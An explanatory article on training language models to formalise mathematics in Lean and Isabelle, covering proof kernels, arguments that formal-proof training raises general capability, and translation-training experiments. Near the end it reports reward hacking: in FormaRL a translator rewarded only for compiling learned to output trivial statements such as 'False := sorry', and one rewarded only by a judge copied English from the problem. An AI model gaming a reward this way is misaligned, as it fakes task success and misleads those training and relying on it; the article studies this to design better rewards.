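# Training language models to formalise arguments in proof assistants, and the concern that it advances general AI capability

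## What it means to formalise an argument in a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a computer program that lets people write mathematical statements and proofs as code and checks every step of each proof. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are the best-known examples. Formalising an argument means rewriting it in the language of such a program. The formal version has to state every step and assumption that the original prose may have left for the reader to supply, so formalising a research paper has often taken a team of specialists months or years.

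Researchers now train language models to translate arguments into a proof assistant's language, a task called autoformalisation. It interests AI safety researchers because people can trust a checked proof without trusting the model that wrote it. Some of them also consider it risky, because they suspect that a model trained to turn loose arguments into exact ones becomes better at reasoning in general. The work would then do more than produce a narrow tool for a single safety task. Judging that concern requires some idea of what the models learn to do, which a theorem from the first week of a university course is enough to show.

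### The sum of two even numbers

A textbook might prove that the sum of two even integers is even as follows. Let a and b be even, so a = 2s and b = 2t for some integers s and t. Then a + b = 2s + 2t = 2(s + t), which is even.

Readers of a proof fill in more details than they notice. The annotations in a teaching page, *Prove that the sum of two even integers is even*, make some of these details explicit. The letters a and b must stand for arbitrary even integers. The proof needs two letters, s and t, for their halves because the halves need not be equal. And s + t must be an integer, which holds because adding integers always gives an integer.

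A beginner's guide from ZIB (2024), the Zuse Institute Berlin, states the theorem in Lean. With plainer names for its parts, it reads:

```
theorem sum_is_even (a b : ℤ) (a_even : Even a) (b_even : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by sorry
```

Here a and b are integers (ℤ), and `a_even` and `b_even` name the assumptions that a and b are even. The conclusion, that a + b is even, comes after the brackets. The word `sorry` stands in for a proof that nobody has written yet. `Even` is defined in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. According to its documentation, a is even if a = r + r for some r, which for integers is equivalent to the textbook's a = 2s.

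Lean users mostly build proofs out of tactics, commands that each carry out or automate a step. While a proof is under way Lean keeps a list of goals, and the Lean reference manual describes a goal as a set of local assumptions together with a statement to prove. A tactic either fails or succeeds and leaves further goals, possibly none. Once the list is empty, the proof is complete. A slightly shortened form of ZIB's proof runs:

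```
theorem sum_is_even (a b : ℤ) (a_even : Even a) (b_even : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := a_even
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := b_even
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

The goal changes as follows.

| After this tactic | Assumptions available | Goal still to prove |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | a is even; b is even | a + b is even |
| `obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := a_even` | a = s + s; b is even | a + b is even |
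| `obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := b_even` | a = s + s; b = t + t | a + b is even |
| `use s + t` | a = s + s; b = t + t | a + b = (s + t) + (s + t) |
| `rw [hs, ht]` | a = s + s; b = t + t | (s + s) + (t + t) = (s + t) + (s + t) |
| `ring` | | none |

The two `obtain` lines unpack the assumptions that a and b are even by naming numbers s and t whose doubles are a and b. The line `use s + t` then gives s + t as the number whose double is a + b, and it is the only line that takes an idea. `rw` (for "rewrite") replaces a and b with what they equal, and `ring` finishes the algebra. The rewriting has to come first because `ring` applies the general laws of addition and multiplication and does not use the assumptions, as the course notes *Interactive Theorem Proving using Lean, Winter 2026/27* explain.

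If the author had written `use s` by mistake, Lean would have accepted the line, since s is an integer. It would have reported an error only at `ring`, two lines later, where the remaining equation is false for most values of t. A proof assistant's error message shows exactly where the proof stopped working, but it may not show why.

In this example the list never holds more than one goal, but in other proofs it can grow before it shrinks. In an example from the Lean tutorial, the goal is "p, and also q and p". The tactic `apply And.intro` replaces it with two goals, "p" and "q and p", and the author then proves each in turn.

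### What the kernel guarantees

Lean's tactics build a complete proof, called a proof term, in a much more basic language, and a small component called the kernel checks it. According to the manual, a faulty tactic can at worst produce a confusing error message, never a wrong proof. The explainer *What is the kernel?* says the kernel is kept small and separate so that it can be trusted. Its main version has about 8,000 lines of code, according to *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture (Freer and Subramanian, 2026). Other programmers have written independent checkers that can repeat its work.

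Freer and Subramanian compare the arrangement to cryptography, where an untrusted party supplies a certificate and a simple procedure checks it. A proof must pass the same check however complicated or unreliable the search for it was, whether a person guessed it or a language model found it after thousands of bad attempts.

When the kernel accepts a theorem, the theorem as written follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Lean has three standard axioms, and the command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. The list also shows if there is a `sorry` anywhere in the chain of earlier results, so a user can tell when a theorem relies on an unfinished proof. The Lean manual's advice on validation classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code rather than with honest mistakes. For high-stakes cases, it describes a stricter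 tool that builds the proof in isolation and compares the theorem proved with a trusted copy of the statement.

Checks of this kind don't establish that a formal statement is faithful, meaning that it has the same meaning as the informal one. For example, if we change ℤ to ℚ, the rational numbers, in the theorem above, the kernel still accepts the five lines, but the theorem is no longer about even numbers in the ordinary sense. Mathlib defines `Even` for anything that can be added, and every rational number is the sum of two equal halves, so every rational number counts as even. Only a reader who understands both the formal and informal statements can judge faithfulness, and models do get it wrong.

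### What Mathlib supplies

Almost nobody starts from bare axioms. Mathlib provides the definition of `Even`, the `ring` tactic, and proved results to build on. By August 2026 it held about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically (Rothgang, 2026, *Introduction to Mathlib*). In March, Freer and Subramanian counted about 266,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions. About 770 people have contributed, and 28 maintainers decide what to include.

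One of those theorems, Mathlib's `Int.even_add`, already covers the example. It states that the sum of two integers is even exactly when both are even or neither is. ZIB's guide points out that Lean can search the library for a result that closes the goal, and that here the search finds a one-line proof. That proof is correct, but it doesn't show a reader why the theorem is true.

The library also has gaps, and filling them can be most of the work. Freer and Subramanian describe formalising a theorem about random sequences whose order does not matter. The formalisation took more than 43,000 lines of Lean, and most of the effort went into measure theory that Mathlib lacked.

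### Proofs as programs

Lean can be both a programming language and a proof assistant because of the Curry-Howard correspondence, under which a proposition is a type and a proof is a program of that type. In ordinary programming, a type specifies what kind of value an expression has, such as an integer or a piece of text. In Lean, "a + b is even" is also a type, and its values are its proofs. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that some number has a property is a pair of the number and a proof that it has the property.

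The even-number theorem is therefore a function. It takes s with a proof that a = s + s, and t with a proof that b = t + t, and returns s + t with a proof that a + b = (s + t) + (s + t). The Lean tutorial writes this function out almost directly, using tactics only for the final equation. Writing a proof is thus a form of writing code for a language model. The kernel checks the proof by checking that the function has the required type, much as a compiler checks types and rejects a program that divides a number by a word.

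### Three tasks for a model

Papers on formalisation train models for different jobs, and results on one need not carry over to another.

Translating a statement means turning the English sentence "the sum of two even numbers is even" into the Lean theorem that has `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean can confirm that the output is grammatical and that every name in it exists, which rules out a lot of nonsense, but it would also accept the version with rational numbers.

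Once a statement has been translated into formal language, the next task is to prove it. The model is given the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof and has to replace that word with a proof. A model trained to do this is called a prover model. The kernel's check is enough to decide whether the model has succeeded, because the statement was fixed in advance. A public benchmark from the Lean developers works this way, and its starter problem, *2 + 2 = 4* in Lean, is about as easy as such a task can be. Within two days around the start of May 2026, users had posted solutions by general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Mistral Large 3, and by Harmonic's specialist system, Aristotle. A problem this easy can't show whether general-purpose or specialist systems are better at proving, but the solutions show that both can be given the same test.

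Formalising a whole informal proof is the most demanding task. The model receives the textbook paragraph and must produce a formal statement and a proof that follows the paragraph's reasoning. It must choose a definition of `Even`, treat s and t as separate variables, and find a Lean counterpart for each step. Lean checks that the proof is valid for the formal statement, but not that it makes the same argument as the paragraph. The one-line proof using `Int.even_add` would pass the kernel's check without formalising any of the paragraph's reasoning. That is enough for someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but not for someone who wants to know whether a particular argument holds up, which is closer to the use that safety researchers have in mind.

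### How models learn the tasks

A language model's training usually begins with pretraining on a very large body of text. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. In symbols, it reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. The text includes program code and, in most cases, some Lean. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, calls Mathlib the dataset that every mathematical AI system trains on (slides, de Moura 2026, in *Lean*).

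Supervised fine-tuning applies the same calculation to a smaller set of chosen examples, which the model learns to imitate. For translation, the examples could be English theorems paired with their Lean versions. Such pairs are scarce because the people who can write them well are busy with other work, so many projects use a model to generate them.

Reinforcement learning does not need examples to copy. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number r, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the average of r. For a prover model, the rule can be as simple as r = 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and r = 0 if not. Given the even-number theorem, a weak model might fail fourteen times out of sixteen, by making wrong choices after `use` or citing lemmas that do not exist, and training would then make the two successful proofs more likely. If all sixteen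 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from them under this rule. The method is attractive because nobody has to mark the answers. Translation has no score that is as reliable and easy to compute, for the reason given above, so its training relies more on examples or on another model's judgement.

### A specialist or a better reasoner?

This training makes a model better at writing Lean, but people disagree about what else it gains. On one view, the model learns little beyond Lean's syntax, the names of Mathlib's lemmas and which tactic closes which goal, and knowing when to call `ring` doesn't help it assess a legal argument or a medical study. On the other view, even the toy example exercises habits of careful reasoning that apply to any subject. The model has to notice an assumption that the author left out, distinguish two quantities that look alike, and supply the missing number s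 + t. If practising these habits in Lean also makes the model better at tasks it did not train on, the improvement is called transfer.

De Moura reports that in early 2026 a general-purpose AI, with no special training for theorem proving, converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always recovers the original, for any file smaller than about a gigabyte. This is good evidence that general ability carries over into formal proof, but it doesn't address the safety concern, which is that training on formal proof improves general ability. To test that, one would train two copies of the same model, one on formal proofs and one on an equal amount of something else, and then compare them on problems that don't involve Lean. The comparison would help show whether training on formal proofs produces a better reasoner or only a specialist in formal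 mathematics.

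## The theoretical argument that formalisation leads to general reasoning

Some researchers expected formal proof to lead to general reasoning well before language models could write much of it. Christian Szegedy, then at Google Research, made a detailed case for this in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2020), arguing that autoformalisation is a promising way for AI systems to learn general-purpose reasoning in mathematics and computer science. In an earlier draft with the same title (Szegedy, 2019), he predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within a decade, and that the best chance of this was to build a superhuman mathematician first.

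### A loop between translation and proof

People have formalised only a tiny fraction of mathematics. A system that could read nothing but formal statements would have little to train on, and its users would have to formalise every new field by hand before it could help them. Szegedy therefore wants one system to learn translation and proof together. In its simplest form it would run as a loop:

1. A translator reads an informal theorem and writes several candidate formal statements.
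2. A prover tries to prove or refute each candidate.
3. The system keeps the statements that it has proved, unless they are trivial.
4. It trains on what it has kept, and starts again.

A better prover can fill larger gaps in an informal argument, and a better translator gives the prover more statements to work on, so improving either one should speed up progress on the other.

This system has no labels showing whether a translation is faithful, but the prover's results provide some evidence. Most textbook theorems are true, so a translation that the prover refutes is almost certainly wrong. Szegedy contrasts this with learning to program from English descriptions alone, where there is no comparable way to detect code that doesn't match its description.

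The third step matters because a true statement can still be a mistranslation. One of Szegedy's proposed tests is to try proving a statement without the facts that the text relies on. Suppose the translator writes the even-number theorem for rational numbers. Every rational number counts as even in Mathlib, so the proof needs neither assumption and the system can reject the statement. But if the translator writes the theorem for natural numbers, the proof needs both assumptions, so the statement passes even though it leaves out the negative integers that the textbook's theorem covers. Szegedy considers this filtering one of the weakest points of the proposal.

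The draft lists four ways the loop could fail. The first translator may be too weak to get it started. A lax filter may feed mistranslations back into training, so translations get worse with each round. The translator may produce mostly statements the prover can never prove or disprove, which would stop progress. Or the system may learn to formalise one field well but never extend to another.

Szegedy thought direct translation too brittle to work and preferred an indirect design. One network, e, turns each formal statement into a vector, a list of numbers, so that statements with similar meanings get similar vectors. A second network, a, takes an image of a page p and predicts the vector of its correct formalisation t(p), so training aims for a(p) ≈ e(t(p)). The prover then derives new statements from theorems it already has, and training rewards it for reaching statements whose vectors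 are close to the prediction. Every statement it reaches is true because it uses only valid steps, but a poor prediction can still lead it to the wrong theorem.

Direct translation worked better than that. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues used a language model to translate competition problems directly into Isabelle. They had a prover attempt the translated problems, retrained it on the proofs it found, and repeated the process. Its success rate on a benchmark of competition problems rose from 29.6% to 35.2%, even though only 38 of the 150 translations they inspected were perfect. Wrong translations can still be useful because the prover can learn from a valid proof even if it proves the wrong theorem. However, they did not retrain the translator, and they tested the prover only on mathematics.

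### How the loop could go beyond human-written data

A model that learns by imitation needs proofs to copy, whereas the training loop needs only theorem statements, because search supplies the proofs and the kernel checks them. Some of those proofs may never have been written down before. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, a 2024 position paper, argues that feedback from formal systems can ease the shortage of training data, and that checking a model's output during use can catch steps it has invented.

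Szegedy's main precedent is AlphaZero, a program that passed human level at go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without studying human games. Mathematics is harder to learn this way. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the player, which keeps the difficulty about right, but a theorem's difficulty does not adjust to the prover's skill. Almost every game has a winner to learn from, whereas a failed proof attempt provides very little information. The number of possible proof steps also keeps growing, because later proofs can use each new theorem.

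Mathematics has no opponent to generate problems, as a game does, but human writing supplies a large stock of them. Szegedy considers letting the system explore by itself, guided by a measure of how interesting a theorem is, but nobody knows how to define one. People might also find the resulting mathematics impossible to read.

### From mathematics to general intelligence

The loop by itself would produce a system that is strong at mathematics. Szegedy extends the argument to general intelligence by defining mathematics broadly, as reasoning about anything that people can specify precisely, including checking a computer chip or working out the consequences of a physical model. A system that can learn any area of mathematics should then be able to learn all the sciences "once they are formalized precisely", and other AI systems could use it as their reasoning component. Translation is a second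 reason to expect generality. Mathematical papers leave assumptions unstated, borrow definitions from textbooks and change the meaning of their notation partway through, so a system that formalises them reliably has to understand language well.

The argument depends heavily on the condition about precise formalisation. In Szegedy's plan, the system would formalise each new subject itself. Checking whether the prover can derive a translated statement helps the system learn to translate, but this signal is much weaker outside mathematics. If the prover cannot derive a medical guideline, the translation may be wrong, or the guideline may rest on trial results and value judgements that no proof could supply. The summary of a later interview, TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, describes the narrower aim of using verified data to train models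 that surpass human scientists in specialised domains.

The broader hope still attracts investment. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies are interested partly because people see combining machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. Their interest is not evidence that the hope is correct.

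### Superhuman mathematics without general automation

Jacob Hilton, a former set theorist who works on AI alignment at the research organisation ARC, relies on a similar mechanism but expects much less from it outside mathematics. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (Hilton, 2025) suggests that for several years around 2030 AI could be vastly better than people at formal subjects but still worse at most white-collar jobs. "Vastly better" here means that the system could take a problem that a human mathematician could have solved in about ten years and return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours.

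The argument starts from games, where researchers have needed relatively little effort to build systems that pass human level once they had an automatic score that was easy to compute. Mathematics can have such a score too, but training on a fixed set of human solutions will not take a model past the people who wrote them. Hilton thinks two further ingredients would be enough, given sufficient scale.

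One requirement is a way to generate problems automatically. The problems have to cover most of the mathematics people care about, and their difficulty has to rise in small steps so that the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

The other ingredient is reliable translation from informal to formal mathematics. Without it, a model might learn to write solutions that fool the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. Hilton finds it hard to see how purely informal grading could be dependable enough at scale, or how a purely formal system could capture what mathematicians find interesting. Hilton sees translation as basically a coding problem, which people find hard largely because it is laborious, and thinks AI is good at laborious work. In Hilton's judgement, neither ingredient had contributed much to progress by 2025, but both could matter more as models approached and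 passed human level. In a 2026 follow-up, *The future of human mathematics*, Hilton writes that the forecast had, if anything, underestimated the pace.

### Whether training needs formal proof

One commenter on Hilton's post doubted the need for translation. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's system used no mathematical software, and former medallists graded its proofs, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). The commenter guessed that the companies had made their models better at checking informal proofs. If that ability improves as fast as the models do, it could provide the training signal that Hilton wants from formalisation, since human mathematicians improved mostly by checking one another's informal proofs.

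Hilton agreed that formalisation had not driven the olympiad results, but suspected that known answers were still important. A solution is much easier to grade against the right number or a model answer, and unsolved problems have neither. Google said, in a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, that it gave the system high-quality solutions to earlier problems. This fits Hilton's guess, though it does not show how much the solutions mattered. Hilton also accepted that informal checking could work in principle, since it works for people. But Hilton thought, though not confidently, that formal checking was the natural next step, because machine learning systems are less robust than people by default and models already use proof assistants more proficiently than most mathematicians do.

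The disagreement matters most when a system searches on a large scale. Suppose an informal checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand. If the system generates a million bad proofs, about a thousand will get through, and training will reward the model for writing more like them. For a fixed formal statement, a sound kernel lets none through. Min, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that formal reasoning can improve through both learning and search, while informal reasoning improves only by learning from data and may level off. This overstates the contrast, because a system can search among informal proofs too, although the quality of that search depends on the checker's error rate.

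The kernel cannot check that a formal statement is a faithful translation of the informal one. Even comparing two formal statements is difficult, as Min and colleagues explain. If two statements count as equivalent whenever each can be proved from the other using all of known mathematics, then any two theorems are equivalent, including 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem. Formalisation therefore moves the fallible judgement from the proof to the statement. This is a considerable gain when the proof runs to a hundred pages and the statement to three lines, but someone or something still has to judge whether the statement is faithful.

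### Where the argument could fail

The kernel accepts any valid proof, whether of a deep theorem or of 2 + 2 = 4. A model rewarded for every accepted proof could keep earning reward by proving trivial sums, so both Szegedy and Hilton rely on human mathematics to decide which problems are worth solving. The loop might then find proofs that no person has found while staying close to the questions people already ask. One reply to Hilton reported mathematicians' impression that the real bottleneck is deciding what to prove. Min and colleagues similarly stress that major discoveries often need new concepts, such as the idea of a group, which led to a proof that no general formula in radicals solves equations of the fifth degree. The kernel can check that a definition is well formed, but a definition is neither true nor false, and its value may become clear only years later.

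Most practical work lacks a formal specification, though some subjects outside mathematics allow one. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2026), Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues surveyed 81 papers, including work on planning and logic puzzles. They note that formal languages can usually express less than informal ones, so a translation keeps only the aspects of meaning that matter for the task. A puzzle about whether all squares are shapes loses almost nothing in translation. When the question is whether a treatment is worth its side effects, the hard part is choosing the premises, and a proof assistant cannot check that choice. Even in hardware verification, where mature tools handle the proving, Min and colleagues observe that writing the specification is the bottleneck.

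Success on checkable tasks also does not guarantee success on others. AlphaZero had a perfect scoring rule and became superhuman at three games, but did not become a general reasoner. Gains might spread more widely in a language model, because it uses the same parameters for every task. Hilton thinks transfer is a significant possibility but expects it to weaken as models move into specialist areas, where progress depends on field-specific intuitions. Mathematical skill seems to transfer little in people, and machine learning systems generally transfer skills less well than people do. Min and colleagues are more hopeful, and cite correlations between models' scores in mathematics, programming and other reasoning. These correlations are weak evidence of transfer, because a larger or better-trained model tends to improve at everything.

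Formal mathematics could also raise general capability even if the skills it teaches transfer only modestly to other tasks. One commenter argued that AI with superhuman skill at everything easy to check could do much of the coding in AI research, and that fully automating research engineering might make AI progress about three times as fast. That would require some ability at tasks without a formal check. Hilton's forecast deliberately excludes AI speeding up AI research, so it is not evidence against this possibility.

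### Proofs, programs and programming ability

Another reply to Hilton appealed to the Curry-Howard correspondence, under which a proof is a program. A superhuman mathematician, or at least a constructive one, would then almost by definition be a superhuman programmer in functional languages such as Lean, where programs consist of functions. This argument has some merit, because a constructive proof that an object exists also shows how to find it. For example, a constructive proof that every list can be sorted contains a sorting method and a guarantee that the method works.

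But the guarantee does not cover speed. A program that tries every ordering of a list until it finds a sorted one satisfies the same specification, and a list of twenty different items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. The kernel would accept either this method or a fast one.

A lot of mathematics is also not constructive. For example, one proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational starts with √2 to the power √2. If that number is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational. The proof is valid but doesn't show which case holds, so it does not yield a program that outputs the right pair of numbers. Lean's standard axioms allow such proofs.

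The correspondence also starts from a given specification, but programmers spend much of their time working out what the specification should be. Szegedy relies little on the correspondence and instead claims that developers could take a system trained on formal mathematics, fine-tune it on a programming language with a precise definition, and have it write the specification, the code and a proof of correctness together. Experiments would be needed to show whether the mathematical training helps.

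### What each view predicts

If Szegedy is right, a model that learns translation and proof together should outperform one that learns either alone, and it should keep improving after the human-written formal examples run out. It should also be able to move into new fields without people formalising them first. The forecast of human-level mathematics is harder to score because mathematicians differ greatly in ability. The essay *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* asks whether there is exactly one human level.

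Hilton's view implies large gains in mathematics, similar progress on software tasks that are easy to check, and much slower progress on work such as running a small business. Transfer should weaken as the mathematics becomes more specialised, and proof assistants should matter more once models attempt problems that have no reference solutions.

The commenter who favoured informal checking would expect models trained without a proof assistant to keep up with those trained with one. Better checking might also carry over to software and AI research, so transfer from mathematics would fit this view as well as Szegedy's. An experiment therefore has to separate the effect of formalisation from the effect of mathematics. If it compares two copies of a model, one should train on formal proofs and the other on informal mathematics. If both improved equally on unrelated subjects, the improvement would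 be due to mathematics rather than formalisation.

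## Training experiments on translating statements into formal language

A model can learn to translate theorems from examples that pair an English theorem with its formal version, but few such pairs exist. In 2022 the Archive of Formal Proofs, one of the largest formal libraries, was 180 megabytes, less than 0.2 per cent of the training data for Codex, OpenAI's programming model at the time. Wu and colleagues knew of almost nothing on the web that put Isabelle code next to an ordinary-language version. Specialists have written pairs by hand, but often only a few hundred at a time, for use as tests. ProofNet, for example, covers 371 problems from undergraduate textbooks. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Weng, Du and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 datasets, of which only two contain both statements and proofs in both languages. Both were made by translating formal material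 from Mathlib into English.

### Prompting and working backwards

Wu and colleagues avoided the shortage by prompting Codex instead of training a translator. Each prompt contained a few worked examples, a new problem and an instruction to translate it into Isabelle. Competition problems usually ask for an answer instead of stating a fact, so the researchers appended the answer to each problem to give the model a proposition to translate.

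Only about a quarter of the 150 translations inspected were perfect, though even imperfect ones helped to train a prover. The most common fault, in 46 of the 150, was a failure to match an English concept with its formal definition. In a separate test, Codex was given a problem about a "linear function" and wrote `linear f`, as if Isabelle already had the right notion under that name. It translated the problem correctly once the prompt included a related example that explained what a line is. Prompting therefore works well when someone can supply examples close to the problem, which is difficult when the problems come from all over mathematics.

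Jiang, Li and Jamnik, in *Multi-language Diversity Benefits Autoformalization*, made training pairs by translating formal statements into English. This is easier than the reverse because a formal statement already contains all the information its English version needs. English statements often leave out details that a formal version must include. For example, a textbook may say that two roots of x² − 3x + 2 = 0 add up to 3, and readers will assume that the roots are different, but a formal version is false unless this condition is included. The team had GPT-4 describe about 244,000 Isabelle statements and 88,000 Lean statements in English, and called the resulting 332,000 pairs MMA.

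A check of 200 of the English descriptions in the MMA dataset found 74 per cent completely correct. The errors are all in the English, because the formal half of each pair is real library code. A model trained on MMA therefore always practises writing valid Isabelle or Lean, but about a quarter of the time it works from a faulty description.

After fine-tuning on MMA, two open models produced statements that needed little or no correction for 29 to 31 per cent of the test problems, up from 0 per cent before. These figures come from inspecting only 50 problems per model from each of two benchmarks. They are best read as the share of usable drafts, because a statement that needs even a small correction is still wrong. Training on Isabelle and Lean together also gave better results than training on either alone for the same number of steps, even though the models saw less of each language. Some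 of what they learned must therefore have carried over from one formal language to the other, though the two tasks are very similar.

### Training on reasoning traces

Later projects also use models to write the formal statements, and rely on filters to remove bad translations. Wu, Huang and colleagues argue in *StepFun-Formalizer* that a translator needs both knowledge of the formal language and the ability to work out what a problem means. They illustrate this with a problem about a buyer who wants at least 550 doughnuts, sold by the dozen at $7.49 a box, so the lowest possible bill is $344.54. Claude 4, a general-purpose model, called a Lean function that does not exist. Kimina-Autoformalizer, a specialist translator, treated $7.49 as the price of a single doughnut.

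The team built one dataset for each ability. For the knowledge dataset, they had Kimina-Autoformalizer translate about 256,000 problems sixteen times each. They discarded translations that did not compile, grouped the rest by whether Lean could prove them equivalent, and kept one translation per problem from the largest group. Another model then removed statements that were oversimplified or contradicted themselves, which left about 183,000 pairs of problems and translations.

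The reasoning dataset has only 5,800 examples. Each started from a problem paired with a formal statement that people had written or reviewed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given both and wrote out the reasoning that leads from the problem to the formal statement. Following a template, it restated the problem, set out its logical structure, listed the mathematical objects, anticipated difficulties in Lean and found a Lean counterpart for each object. The team fine-tuned a general reasoning model first on pairs of problems and formal statements, then on these reasoning traces, and then trained it with reinforcement learning.

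The larger of the two models, with 32 billion parameters, matched the reference statement on its first attempt for 40.5 per cent of problems in FormalMATH-Lite, a mixed benchmark, and 26.7 per cent in ProverBench. Kimina-Autoformalizer scored 35.1 and 13.3 per cent, and OpenAI's general-purpose o3-pro scored 22.6 and 24.7 per cent. On combinatorics problems, which often describe complicated real-world situations, the new model scored 6.9 per cent and o3-pro scored 9.0 per cent.

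The reasoning traces improved the smaller model more than the pairs did. With sixteen attempts per problem, the model matched 37.9 per cent of the ProverBench statements. It matched 37.4 per cent when trained without the 183,000 pairs, and 25.3 per cent without the 5,800 traces. Training on Claude 4's own reasoning worked less well than using the template, at 33.3 per cent, because much of that reasoning was about solving the problems instead of translating them.

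This result counts against the idea that translation is mainly memorising Lean syntax and library names. But the base model was already strong at informal mathematics, and the team tested only formalisation, so the experiment cannot show whether training on translation improves reasoning elsewhere.

### Looking up definitions and repairing mistakes

*MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that reads a theorem in English, identifies which concepts it needs to check, and searches Mathlib for them. It then writes a Lean statement using the search results. Lean compiles the statement, and a separate model judges whether it means the same as the English. If either check fails, the system tries again using the error message or the judge's comments, for up to three rounds.

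One of their examples concerns a group G with subgroups K and H, where K is normal in H, meaning that hkh⁻¹ is in K for any h in H and k in K. The system first wrote `K.Normal`, which in Mathlib means that K is normal in G. That is a stronger assumption, so the formal theorem covered fewer cases than the original. It compiled, but the judge flagged the difference. After a second search found Mathlib's definition, the system wrote out the condition for elements of H only.

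The team ran the procedure with two models on three sets of algebra problems to find out which parts of it help. The table gives the average percentage of statements that compiled and passed the judge.

| Procedure | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 26.4 | 7.4 |
| One attempt with library search | 29.0 | 8.6 |
| Three independent attempts | 41.1 | 18.8 |
| Up to three rounds of repair | 40.8 | 28.8 |
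| Repair and library search | 48.0 | 36.2 |

Search alone adds little. Repair works much better than fresh attempts for one model and no better for the other, but combining search with repair works best for both.

The procedure produced about 367,000 pairs, nearly a third of which needed a second or third round. Because the original attempts were full of errors and detours, Pu and colleagues had a model write a clean line of reasoning for each pair, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the results. They also compared a model trained on 100,000 of these pairs with one trained on 100,000 examples from an earlier collection, FineLeanCorpus. The two models' statements compiled about equally often, at 77 and 78 per cent, but 60 per cent of the first model's statements also passed the check on meaning, compared with 47 per cent of the second's.

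After reinforcement learning, the finished model, MathForm-8B, produced a statement that compiled for 88 per cent of problems across six benchmarks, and a statement that also passed the judge for 72 per cent. It outperformed every other specialist translator in the comparison, including models four times its size. These scores are generous, because a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts passes. When human experts checked one random attempt per problem on a difficult algebra set, MathForm-8B scored 42 per cent, only slightly above the next-best specialist's 41 per cent.

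Two general-purpose models preserved meaning better than MathForm-8B, although their output compiled less often. Qwen3.7-Plus passed the judge on 83 per cent of problems and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 77. Specialist training had made a small model very good at writing valid Lean, but it still did not understand the problems as well as a strong general model. The comparison does not separate the effect of specialisation from that of size.

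### Rewarding a faithful translation

When projects train a translator by reinforcement learning, they usually combine Lean's verdict on whether a statement compiles with a second model's judgement of its meaning. For an informal theorem x and a proposed formal statement y, Pu and colleagues use a reward that amounts to

r(x, y) = C(y) × S(x, y)

where C(y) is 1 if y compiles and 0 otherwise, and S(x, y) is 1 if the judge decides that x and y mean the same and 0 otherwise. An attempt has to pass both checks to earn anything.

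A common training method compares a model's attempts at the same problem, such as four attempts at the theorem that the sum of two even integers is even. Attempt i gets an advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation), where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

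| Attempt | Advantage if r = C | Advantage if r = C × S |
|---|---|---|
| A faithful statement that compiles | +1 | +1.73 |
| `theorem t : 2 + 2 = 4 := by sorry` | +1 | −0.58 |
| The right idea with `Even` misspelt | −1 | −0.58 |
| The right idea with a bracket missing | −1 | −0.58 |

If the reward depends only on compilation, training encourages 2 + 2 = 4 as strongly as the faithful translation and discourages the two near misses. Suppose serious attempts compile 40 per cent of the time and half of those that compile are faithful. Serious attempts then receive an average reward of 0.4, while 2 + 2 = 4 always receives 1. The model therefore gets the most reward by giving that answer to every problem, and training pushes it further in that direction over time. With the combined reward and an accurate judge, serious attempts average 0.2 and 2 + 2 = 4 receives 0.

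Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) observed this collapse in *FormaRL* when they removed the judge from their reward. Given a problem in complex analysis, the trained model wrote `theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant: False := sorry`. The name sounds relevant, but the statement is just "false". Lean accepts it because it is a well-formed proposition and `sorry` stands in for the missing proof. All of this model's outputs compiled, but none matched the original problem. When the team removed the compiler check instead, the model learned to copy English from the problem into its answer. The judge approved 75 per cent of these outputs, but almost none compiled.

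With both checks, training needed only 859 English problems and no reference translations. A 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on ProofNet rose from 4 to 26 per cent. The training problems included ProofNet's, so the increase from 2.4 to 9.6 per cent on a new set of textbook problems is a fairer measure.

The judge's accuracy limits how reliable the combined reward can be. One model that Huang and colleagues tested as a judge caught about 80 per cent of deliberately altered ProofNet statements. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 16 per cent chance of catching every one of eight wrong translations (0.797⁸ ≈ 0.16), and reinforcement learning makes far more than eight attempts.

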